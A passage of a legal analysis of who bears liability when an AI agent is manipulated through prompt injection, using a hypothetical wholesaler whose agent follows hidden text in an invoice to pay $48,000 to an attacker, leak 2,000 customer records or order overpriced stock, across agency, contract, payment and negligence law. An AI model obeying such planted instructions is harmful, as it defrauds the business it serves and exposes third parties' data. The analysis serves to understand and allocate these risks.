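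On the purpose reading, an agent has authority to act only for the purpose for which that authority was granted. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), which applies agency law and the economics of delegation to the control of AI agents, cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people who hold power for others are always able to use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. Wu's proposal on hacking law also rests on the principle that purpose limits authority. Under that principle, a task set by the attacker would fall outside the agent's authority.

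The purpose reading more accurately describes what went wrong, but an outsider usually cannot see why a business gave its agent a permission. The fairer reading depends on what the person making the claim knew.

#### The attacker as the other party

The attacker should lose on both readings, even if he argues that he may keep the $48,000 because the wholesaler's own system approved the invoice. On the purpose reading, the agent had no authority to serve him, and he cannot claim apparent authority because he knew why it acted. On the permission reading, the approval was the wholesaler's act, but the attacker obtained it by fraud, and the law lets a victim of fraud undo the resulting contract or payment.

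This result is harder to justify when the other party is a real business. A buyer might hide an instruction in its order form telling any AI agent to grant the largest discount it can. The buyer has not lied about who it is or what it wants, but it would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the wholesaler had agreed to the discount, since it concealed the request from everyone at the wholesaler who could have refused.

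#### An innocent party who relied on the agent

The choice between the readings matters most to an honest firm that acts on a message from the manipulated agent. Under a test based only on purpose, the firm would bear a loss caused by a hidden instruction in someone else's mailbox, whereas a test based only on permission would bind the wholesaler even to a message that no sensible recipient would have believed.

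Apparent authority avoids both results because the firm saw only what the wholesaler showed it, not the agent's settings or the reasons for them. If the wholesaler gave the agent an email address at its own domain, let it confirm orders for months and honoured every one, the firm has good reason to trust the next confirmation. If the same address had only sent payment notices, the firm should telephone the wholesaler before relying on a sudden order for machinery.

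A similar rule covers false statements. Under § 7.08 of the Restatement, a principal can be liable for a tort that a human agent commits through statements made with apparent authority, even if the human agent acted only for her own benefit. This would matter in a real version of the bunq test, because a customer who believed the phishing message would have relied on the bank's own channel. The analogy is imperfect because the outsider, not anyone acting for the bank, committed the fraud. If a court accepted the analogy, though, it would not matter whose purpose the message served.

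#### Strangers who are harmed

The 2,000 customers did not rely on anything the agent told them, so apparent authority does not help them. They would need to show that someone committed a tort for which the wholesaler is responsible.

The frolic exception covers employees who abandon their work for ends of their own. The wholesaler might invoke it, since sending customer records to a criminal served no purpose of its business. But a clerk who mails the customer list to a fake auditor thinks she is doing her job, and she remains within the scope of her employment. The manipulated agent is more like that clerk than like a thief, because it was processing the mail as the wholesaler had set it to do. In 2000 the law professor Margaret Jane Radin wrote that computers do not go off on frolics of their own. Kolt considers the remark dated, but it still seems roughly right for this case.

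The customers face a more serious obstacle, because an employer is vicariously liable only if its employee committed a tort. The clerk is negligent if a reasonable person would have seen through the fake auditor, but software has no duty of care and so cannot be negligent. A court could hold the wholesaler liable if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent, but that would be a new rule.

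A court would also have to decide who counts as the employer. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) summarises a test by the legal scholar Anat Lior that identifies the principal by involvement, supervision and direct control. The test could identify both the wholesaler, which set the permissions and could watch the agent's work, and the provider, which may have run the harness. Gabison and Xian note that a business is usually not vicariously liable for an independent contractor it hires. If the provider operated the agent as a service, the wholesaler could argue that it is not vicariously liable for the same reason. A court may prefer to avoid these questions and ask whether the wholesaler was itself careless in choosing or supervising the agent.

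### Statutes on automated contracts

Legislatures dealt with contracts made by software long before language models existed. The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. UETA applies between parties who have agreed, even informally, to deal electronically, and leaves most of contract law unchanged.

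UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to electronic records without human review. Under Section 14, such programs can form a contract with each other or with a person, even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", which, according to the comment, includes acts of the person's electronic agent.

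These provisions favour the permission reading. The comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and state that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. But the drafters had in mind a machine that stays within "the technical strictures of its preset programming", such as a computer that reorders stock when supplies run low. They foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared.

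Section 9 also has limits that could help the wholesaler. Even after a record is attributed to someone, its effect depends on the context and surrounding circumstances. The comments mention fraud and forgery as reasons a record might not count against the person whose signature it carries. They also suggest that a security procedure can show that a message came from a business when the business blames a hacker.

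That last suggestion works poorly for a manipulated agent. The drafters were thinking of a hacker who impersonates the business, and a digital signature or access code helps to expose him. The wholesaler's agent would pass every such check even while following a stranger's instructions, because its messages really do come from the wholesaler's account.

#### Mistakes under section 10

Section 10 covers changes and errors in messages between the parties. It protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, if the agent gave her no chance to correct it. She can undo the transaction if she promptly reports the error, returns what she received and has not benefited from it. The wholesaler cannot use this rule because the error came from its own software. The comments call that a "system error" and leave it to the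 ordinary law of mistake unless the parties have agreed on a security procedure.

If the parties agreed on a security procedure and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught, under section 10 of UETA. Security procedures include callbacks, so if the wholesaler and its trading partner had agreed that the partner would telephone to confirm large orders, and the partner never called, the wholesaler would have a good argument for cancelling. The partner might reply that section 10 does not apply because planted text corrupted the order before anyone transmitted it. But the comments to UETA include a fairly similar example, in which the buyer's own computer changes an order for 100 items to 1,000.

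#### The UNCITRAL model law

The more recent Model Law on Automated Contracting was written with AI in mind. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for governments (UNCITRAL, 2025). As a model law, it binds nobody until a country enacts it.

Under Article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. The wholesaler could argue from this wording that it used the system to pay genuine suppliers, and that only the attacker used it to pay a criminal. The guide gives this argument some support, because it lists control over the action and benefit from it among the factors that may identify the user.

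The argument probably fails. Another factor is who deployed the system. The guide discusses "third-party interference" under Article 8, which applies only after an action has been attributed to a party. Article 7 also expressly leaves open the legal consequences of attribution and, according to the guide, does not displace agency law.

Article 8 is optional for countries that enact the model law. The guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its system's output, and Article 8 softens it. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions are met:

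- the party to which the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

This would be a good rule for manipulated agents. It would protect an honest firm that had no reason to be suspicious, but not the attacker, who knew that the wholesaler did not expect the payment. It is also close to apparent authority, but a court can apply it without pretending that software has beliefs. An honest firm might object that every business should now expect prompt injection. The better answer is that Article 8 refers to the particular action, and a business can know that its agent might be manipulated without expecting it to buy 500 heaters.

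The parties can replace Article 8 with their own rule. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not approved these terms as of May 2026.

### Three decisions about automated systems

The best-known court decisions on responsibility for automated systems show how judges reason about such systems, but none involved an outsider who manipulated the software. Each decision leaves the wholesaler some room to argue.

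#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, and the airline refused to refund him. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, reports that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

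The tribunal in Moffatt found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not hold that a company is liable for every output regardless of fault. A company whose chatbot gave false information because of planted text could therefore argue that it had taken reasonable care, an argument Air Canada had little evidence to support. Moffatt is also a better precedent for people who rely on an agent's words than for strangers.

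#### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and sued Workday for discrimination after being rejected. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed some of his claims to proceed. It accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers under the discrimination statutes, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting applicants. At this early stage, the court ruled only on whether his allegations were sufficient and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

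The agent in that ruling is Workday, a company that can consent, owe duties and pay damages. Frankfurt Kurnit reads the case as suggesting that an AI vendor can be directly liable, as well as the business that deploys its product. The wholesaler could try a similar argument against its provider. If the provider had taken over the accounts department's work, it might be a legal agent with its own duties, including the duty under § 8.09 to act only within its actual authority. But *Mobley* is a ruling on discrimination statutes, and a provider that merely supplied software would deny that it had agreed to act for anyone.

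#### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's 2020 decision in *Quoine v B2C2* is the most useful of the three for contracts. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also posted orders on it through its own program. In April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine, that program malfunctioned and the market emptied. The exchange's software then forced other customers to buy from B2C2, a trading firm, at roughly 250 times the normal price, which B2C2's program had been offering in case the market ran out of other orders. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

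A majority of the court held that Quoine had broken its contract and could not rely on its customers' mistake. A one-sided mistake normally undoes a contract only if the other party knew of it, but here computer programs made the trades on both sides. Because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority examined what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the software up to the time of the trades. He had not set the price to exploit someone's mistake. Lord Mance dissented and would have allowed the trades to be undone, because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

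The majority's method is difficult to apply to a language model, since no programmer chose its answer to a particular email. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the system was used, but left the matter to judges. Lord Mance's approach seems better for manipulated agents, because it depends on what a sensible person would have thought of the transaction, so a court need not search for knowledge that nobody had.

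#### The defence that the AI did it

California has written part of *Moffatt*'s reasoning into a statute. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This hardly affects a business whose agent was manipulated, because the wholesaler would blame the attacker rather than the software, and the statute preserves defences based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

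### Agency law as a rule or as a model

Some scholars would solve these problems by making software a legal agent. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that this would protect the people who use and deal with programs more than it would give programs rights, because everyone could rely on a large body of settled law. The wholesaler would benefit because it could argue that its software had exceeded its authority, as it could with a human agent.

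Treating an AI agent as a legal agent might not benefit the third party. When a human agent makes a contract without the power to bind the principal, § 6.10 of the Restatement generally lets the third party sue the agent for wrongly implying that she had authority. An AI agent has no money and cannot be sued. The business could therefore use the principal's defence that the agent lacked authority, but the third party would not have the remedy that makes this defence fair, unless the law also required insurance or a fund behind each AI agent.

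Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong when people delegate work to AI, and to suggest principles for addressing it. Because instructions are always incomplete, a human agent must interpret them as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes ask for clarification. The agent must also be loyal, which under § 8.05 includes not using the principal's confidential information for a third party. An AI agent that met these standards would have questioned the change of bank details and refused to send the records. Kolt recognises that loyalty is hard to engineer, and compares the task to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people really want.

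Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, go further and reject applying agency law directly to software. They treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look for technical ways to satisfy it. One is the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, because an agent can do on a seller's system only what the seller's API accepts. They also propose training models to value loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, and designing agents to explain their actions so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes.

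This is sensible engineering advice, but APIs offer limited protection against manipulation. The bank's API accepted the $48,000 payment because the request was valid in every technical respect. Training for loyalty is more relevant, since it concerns whose instructions an agent should follow, though no training has yet made models immune to planted text. Better design also doesn't settle who should pay for an attack that has already succeeded, so courts will still need agency law or something like it.

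The two uses of agency law are compatible. Courts can apply its rules on third parties directly to the wholesaler, which is a legal person and created whatever impression the honest firm relied on. The rules on belief, loyalty and intention assume a human agent, and are more useful as a standard for designers. Raji and Bashir caution that agency approaches rely heavily on the common law, so the results may not apply in countries with other legal traditions.

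### A bad contract with an innocent firm

Suppose the hidden text had told the wholesaler's agent to buy overpriced stock rather than to send money. It instructs the agent to accept an honest manufacturer's standing offer of 500 heaters at $90 each, or $45,000 in total, when the usual price is $60 each. The attacker is a rival who wants to burden the wholesaler with the expensive stock. The agent emails its acceptance to the manufacturer, which knows nothing of the manipulation.

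Under UETA, a contract can form without human review, and the email is probably the wholesaler's act. If the agent had placed orders with the manufacturer before, apparent authority leads to the same result. The wholesaler's best argument is that it set up the agent to pay bills, not to buy stock. Permission to send email is not authority to order heaters, and a manufacturer that had never received an order from the accounts address would find it harder to show that it reasonably believed the agent had that authority.

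If there is a contract, the wholesaler could plead mistake. Under § 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party that alone was mistaken generally has to show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcement would be unconscionable. A price 50% above the usual one would not alert most sellers to a mistake, and a court would not find it unconscionable. At $900 a heater, though, the manufacturer should have suspected an error. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law would distinguish between these prices in much the same way.

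The rule on fraud by outsiders may help the wholesaler more. Under § 164 of the same Restatement, a party whose agreement resulted from a stranger's misrepresentation can cancel the contract, unless the other party has in good faith given value or materially relied on the contract. The wholesaler therefore has a reasonable case for cancelling if it finds the order within an hour, before the manufacturer has done anything, but probably not once the manufacturer has built or shipped the heaters. The wholesaler would also have to show that the email misrepresented something and that relying on the misrepresentation was justified. A hidden command alone may not count as a false statement.

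The wholesaler can also lose a good defence by what it does after the purchase. If it sells the heaters after discovering the manipulation, it has probably ratified the purchase and owes the full $45,000. It should instead tell the manufacturer immediately and leave the goods untouched.

If the wholesaler is bound and refuses delivery, it would normally owe the manufacturer's loss rather than the whole price. The manufacturer could sell the heaters elsewhere for about $30,000 and claim the remaining $15,000, plus its extra costs. If the manufacturer could prove only estoppel, a court might limit its claim to what it lost by relying on the email, such as the cost of shipping.

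The answer could change if the attacker were a salesman working for the manufacturer on commission. He would then be the manufacturer's human agent, and a principal generally cannot enforce a contract that its agent obtained by fraud, even if the principal knew nothing about the fraud. The wholesaler could cancel the order even after the heaters had arrived.

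## Who bears the loss when a manipulated agent sends a payment

The attacker has the wholesaler's $48,000 and is unlikely to return it, so the wholesaler, its bank, the receiving bank and the supplier must divide the loss. Courts have dealt with this problem before, because criminals have been emailing false bank details to accounts departments for years. In those cases, as in the invoice case, a payment made with valid credentials went to the wrong person.

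### US business payments and the authorized order

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wire transfers and most other electronic payments between American businesses. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), all 50 states have adopted it in nearly identical form. Virginia's version appears in *Issue and Acceptance of Payment Order*, in the Code of Virginia. Under section 4A-202(a), a payment order counts as the customer's authorized order if the customer authorized it or is bound by it under agency law.

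A hacker took over the email account of Harborview Capital Partners' chief executive and told the firm's account manager to wire money to Hong Kong. She sent four wires totalling $1.4 million and confirmed the details each time the bank, Cross River, contacted her. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Complaint dismissed where hacker induced wire transactions authorized by bank's customer* (2022) explains that a federal court in New Jersey held that she had authorized the wires even though the hacker had tricked her, so it never considered whether the bank's security checks were good enough. The court dismissed the complaint without prejudice, and a later opinion by Judge McNulty, in *Harborview Capital Partners, LLC v. Cross River Bank*, notes that Harborview filed an amended complaint. Another customer lost in New York in *Niram, Inc. v. Sterling National Bank* (Vyskocil, 2023), after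 a spoofing attack cost it more than $8.5 million.

The wholesaler's bank would compare the agent to Harborview's account manager, who still had authority to pay even though the hacker deceived her. The wholesaler would reply that the account manager decided to pay, whereas nobody at the wholesaler decided anything. This argument has some force, since software cannot be a legal agent. But it may not help the wholesaler much, because Article 4A has a second rule for orders that the customer never authorized. Its drafters thought agency law was of little use when a bank sees only a message on a screen and cannot tell who caused it.

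### When the bank's checks bind the customer

Under section 4A-202(b), even an unauthorized order binds the customer if the bank and the customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code or a callback. The bank must also prove that it accepted the order in good faith and followed the procedure and any written instruction from the customer restricting payments.

An agent with valid credentials will pass most such procedures, so the wholesaler would have to challenge the procedure itself. A judge would consider the size and type of the wholesaler's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures similar banks and customers use. Checking that an order came from a known email address, IP address or telephone number is not enough by itself.

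A procedure also counts as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one and agreed in writing to be bound by payments made under it. This rule could easily apply to a firm that uses agents. Many banks offer business customers dual approval, in which one person enters a payment and another releases it. If the wholesaler declined dual approval so that its agent could pay bills overnight, it probably can't succeed in arguing that the procedure it chose was unreasonable.

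A written instruction to the bank gives better protection. Suppose the wholesaler had told the bank never to pay a new account number without calling a named manager, and the bank paid anyway. The bank could hardly call the payment order authorized, and it could not rely on its security procedure. It would have to refund the $48,000 with interest, and it cannot contract out of that duty.

Section 4A-203 also lets the customer recover the loss from an unauthorized order that passed every check. The customer must prove that the order was not caused, directly or indirectly, by anyone it had entrusted with payments, by anyone who obtained access to its "transmitting facilities", or by anyone who obtained, from a source it controlled, information that helped to breach the security procedure. The customer's own fault is irrelevant.

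To use this rule, the wholesaler would have to argue that the attacker only sent an email and never had access to its payment systems, but suing him under the CFAA would require it to argue that he had access through the agent. A court could reconcile the two arguments by reading "access" differently in each statute. The bank's position seems stronger under Article 4A, because the order came from the wholesaler's own system and the bank could not see the email behind it.

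### The right name on the wrong account

The agent changed the supplier's bank details but not the supplier's name, so the payment order probably named the supplier and gave the attacker's account number. *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (Niemeyer and Wynn, 2025) is the leading recent decision on such a mismatch.

Studco, a metal fabricator in New York, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for more than nine years. In October 2018 it received an email, apparently from Olympic, with new bank details. The sender's domain ended in .net instead of .com, and the new account was at a local credit union in Virginia, although Olympic was based in Ohio. Studco sent four payments totalling $558,868.71 without checking the new details. The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, who had answered a job advertisement and apparently believed she was handling money for a real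 estate business. The credit union's software flagged that the name on each payment didn't match the name on the account, but it produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day and nobody read them.

The trial judge ordered the credit union to repay everything, but the Fourth Circuit reversed in March 2025. Under section 4A-207, the receiving bank may rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. It has no duty to compare them, and carelessly missing a mismatch does not count as knowledge. The court also thought it fair for the loss to fall on the business that dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number. The investigators never identified the thieves, and nobody recovered the money.

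This probably defeats the wholesaler's claim against the attacker's bank, since the rule is the same whether a clerk or an AI agent entered the number. The wholesaler has a better chance against its own bank. Under section 4A-207(c), a business need not pay for an order with a mismatched name and number if the person who received the money was not entitled to it. However, the bank can still charge the business if it proves it had given notice that other banks might pay by number alone. Banks commonly put this notice in their account terms, so recovering the $48,000 could depend on terms the wholesaler accepted years earlier. The wholesaler loses this argument if the hidden text also told the agent to change the payee's name.

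How quickly the wholesaler acts may matter more than any of these rules. It can cancel the order if its notice gives the bank a reasonable chance to act before accepting the order. Once the attacker's bank has accepted the payment, cancellation generally needs that bank's agreement, and any recovery is limited to what the bank can get back from the attacker.

### Whether the supplier must still be paid

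The supplier delivered its goods but has not been paid. Paying a thief does not normally settle a debt to someone else, so the wholesaler must pay another $48,000, bringing its total to $96,000. Studco also paid Olympic a second time.

A buyer may have a defence if the seller helped cause the mistake. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (Siler, 2018), an Indiana car dealer agreed to buy 20 Ford Explorers from an Ohio dealer for about $736,225. A hacker who had got into the email account of the seller's sales manager asked for payment by wire. The buyer wired the money to the hacker and collected the cars. According to Delaware Banker (2019), the two dealers had previously exchanged checks, so a request for a wire was unusual.

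The trial court ordered the buyer to pay the full price again. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Nigerians Phish a B2B Transaction & Steal $736k* (2017), asked whether leaving an email account insecure was worse than overlooking messages from strange addresses. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for a trial on whether either dealer's lack of ordinary care had helped the hacker succeed, with the loss to be divided accordingly. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent.

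In the invoice case, the attacker forged the supplier's invoice without touching the supplier's systems, so the supplier has no fault that a court could weigh against the wholesaler's. If the attacker had sent the invoice from the supplier's hacked mailbox, the wholesaler could ask the court to divide the loss between the two companies. The court would also examine the wholesaler's decision to let software change bank details based on an email.

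Businesses sometimes compromise rather than sue each other. In the Sixth Circuit case *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty & Surety Co.* (2018), a manufacturer had paid an impostor instead of its supplier. It then paid the supplier about half of the debt, and the two agreed that payment of the rest would depend on an insurance claim.

### American consumers

Suppose a homeowner uses a similar agent to pay her builder, and hidden text makes it send $48,000 to an attacker. If the money leaves her account by an ordinary electronic transfer, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, protect her. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days generally bears no more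 than $50 of the loss, and her carelessness does not increase that amount.

Under an exception in Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorized if the consumer gave her card, code or login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make transfers. Goodwin reads the exception as covering AI agents, even when they do something the consumer never intended. On that view, the homeowner bears the whole $48,000.

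That reading can be challenged because the exception concerns a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. The bank would have to argue that she gave her login to the provider. That argument works if the provider holds the login on its servers, but if the agent runs on her own computer, she may not have given her login to anyone. The bank would then argue that she made the transfer herself with a tool, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's users, and that the transfer was therefore not unauthorized. She would argue that the attacker initiated it.

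Guidance on ordinary fraud offers the homeowner only limited help. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorized if a thief makes it with login details he obtained by fraud. If the hidden text had made the agent send her password to the attacker, and he had logged in and taken the $48,000 himself, she would have a strong claim to a refund. Instead, the agent made the payment for him, which brings her closer to the customer in *Wilkins*, the subject of *Federal court rules that bank doesn't have to reimburse fraudulent Zelle transfers* (Sosnicki, Zschoche and Hogrefe, 2023). Such different results for the same theft are hard to justify, particularly since she knew nothing about it in either case.

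No regulator has settled who bears this loss. Chargeflow (2026), a company that helps merchants with payment disputes, found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as of November. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) says it is uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to agentic payments. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed an interpretive rule that, according to Payments Dive, was meant to reinforce consumers' rights when they use newer digital payment tools. The CFPB withdrew the proposal that May.

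Who bears the loss also depends on the type of payment. The Act exempts wire transfers, but the CFPB's view is that it still covers the non-wire parts of a transaction that includes a wire, and Gygi (2025) argues that courts should follow that view. For credit cards, Regulation Z treats a charge as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this could cover charges made by an agent that exceeded its instructions. But cardholders can dispute charges for goods that never arrived, and the merchant usually bears that loss.

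### The UK's reimbursement scheme

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026* gives the cap as £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The sending firm can deduct up to £100. The scheme covers consumers, charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover. It excludes card payments, international payments, ordinary disputes with a seller, and grossly negligent customers who were not vulnerable.

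The homeowner's $48,000 is well under the cap at any recent exchange rate. But the scheme applies when a criminal deceives or manipulates *the consumer* into making a payment, and the homeowner may never have seen the invoice. Pinsent Masons expects the scheme will need to be extended to cover agents manipulated through prompt injection. Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators could use the scheme as a model for allocating losses from agent payment fraud, which also implies that it does not clearly cover those losses now.

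The customer might do better to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, without the £85,000 cap, and the customer bears no more than £35 unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. The bank would argue that she consented in advance when she connected the agent, and she would reply that she agreed only to payments to her builder.

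Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) lists manipulated online content as one way an agent can go wrong within a broad permission. It treats the substance of the agent's authority as the real question, and warns that making users responsible for every technically permitted payment would make agent payment services hard to trust. This applies the purpose reading from agency law to a bank's customer. The cost would fall on banks, which would have to refund payments that looked normal to them.

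An English wholesaler with more than a few staff would fall outside the APP scheme. It could still argue that the payment was unauthorised, unless its contract with the bank excluded the relevant rules, which the Regulations allow for larger businesses. It would have little protection at common law. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must generally carry out a customer's own instruction, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. A bank must check when it has reason to suspect that a human agent is giving instructions without the customer's authority, but a routine supplier payment within the AI agent's usual limit would raise no such suspicion.

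The government recognises the gap. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments" (reported by Payment Expert, 2026). HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asked in July whether the rules on consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The consultation closed on October 6, and according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK payment services regulation 2026* (2026), nothing had yet changed for firms.

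### The EU's current and future rules

Current EU law, the second Payment Services Directive, also separates authorised payments from unauthorised ones. A bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer usually bears no more than €50. The bank has no general duty to refund an authorised payment that a fraudster induced. As in the United States, a bank that sends the money to the account number on the order has normally met its obligations.

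The new Payment Services Regulation will change which payments count as unauthorised. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* reports that if a fraudster "initiates or changes a transaction", it will count as unauthorised and the payment firm will be liable. The homeowner could argue that the attacker initiated her payment by planting the instruction, and her bank would answer that the agent initiated it with her permission. Which argument succeeds will depend heavily on the regulation's final wording and the first judgments.

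A separate refund for impersonation fraud would not help her. RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* describes the refund as covering fraud by criminals who pose as staff of a bank or payment firm, but this attacker posed as a builder.

The Regulation will also require payment firms to compare the payee's name with the account number on all credit transfers. Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* notes that only some firms have to do this now, for certain transfers. The check would have caught the mismatch in both the invoice case and *Studco*. But an agent that pays bills unattended may receive the bank's warning itself, and the same hidden text could include an instruction to continue. A payer that continues after a proper warning will find it hard to blame the bank.

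None of this is in force yet. EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, and the European Parliament's economic committee approved the texts on May 5, 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). HM Treasury still called the agreement provisional in July. In *RegRally Insights* (2026), Ecovis expects the Regulation to apply about 21 months after official publication, which means 2028 at the earliest.

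### Signed consent in agent payment schemes

Payment companies are trying to reduce these disputes by recording what the user agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are signed digital records in which any later change can be detected. In AP2's first version, a user who is present signs a cart mandate showing the exact goods, price and seller. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the user's bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

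The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in the same month, relies more on limiting what the agent can spend. The agent passes the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The seller remains responsible for refunds and disputed charges, as in any other online sale.

Neither protocol replaces payment law or the card networks' rules on disputes. The networks have also added their own conditions. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agentic payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, apply limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Following these rules will probably protect a company from network fines, but a customer can still sue the company for exceeding the authority she gave it.

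Most of this work concerns shopping with cards, while the wholesaler pays suppliers by bank transfer. Signed mandates could still be used for supplier invoices, but might not help the wholesaler recover the $48,000. If it had signed a mandate allowing its agent to pay supplier invoices of up to $50,000, the attacker's invoice would have met the mandate's conditions. The bank could then produce the wholesaler's own signature as evidence that the payment was authorized.

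If a narrower mandate had listed each supplier's account number and required a person to sign any change, the agent could not have produced a valid mandate for the attacker's account. The bank could have refused the payment automatically, and if it had paid anyway, the wholesaler would have had signed proof that it never agreed. The person approving a change would still need to confirm the number with the supplier by telephone, because the forged invoice would look just as convincing on an approval screen.

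## Whether the deployer was careless or the agent defective

Under payment law, the wholesaler will probably lose its $48,000 and still owe the supplier. It can try to recover the money from the provider by arguing that a properly built agent would have ignored the hidden text. The 2,000 customers can argue that the wholesaler should not have given such an agent access to their records. Claims like these usually rest on negligence, which depends on how the defendant behaved. A claim against the provider can also rest on product liability, which depends on whether the agent was defective and can make even a careful manufacturer pay.

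### What a negligence claim has to prove

An American claimant suing for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. English law is much the same. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, sees no conceptual reason why negligence cannot cover harm from AI.

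Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote the group's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which came out in July 2026. It is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

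The basic test of causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The customers can meet it fairly easily. If the wholesaler had restricted its agent to emailing approved addresses, the records would not have reached the attacker. The wholesaler has a harder case against the provider, because it has to show that better training or filtering would have stopped this particular email. A model's response can vary between runs, so the provider could answer that a better version might have failed too. An expert could run the email several hundred times through the agent and through a better-protected version, and compare how often each paid.

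### When the attacker's crime breaks the chain

Both defendants would blame the attacker, and courts often hold that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UKJT thinks that when a criminal misuses an AI system, its developer or deployer will not usually have to pay. The exceptions are a system that was obviously dangerous and misuse that the defendant should have prevented.

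*Stansbie v Troman* (1948) shows how the second exception works. A decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked when he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because a locked door was supposed to prevent theft. The rule is the same under § 449 of the American Restatement (Second) of Torts. If the likelihood of someone else's act makes the defendant's conduct negligent, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime.

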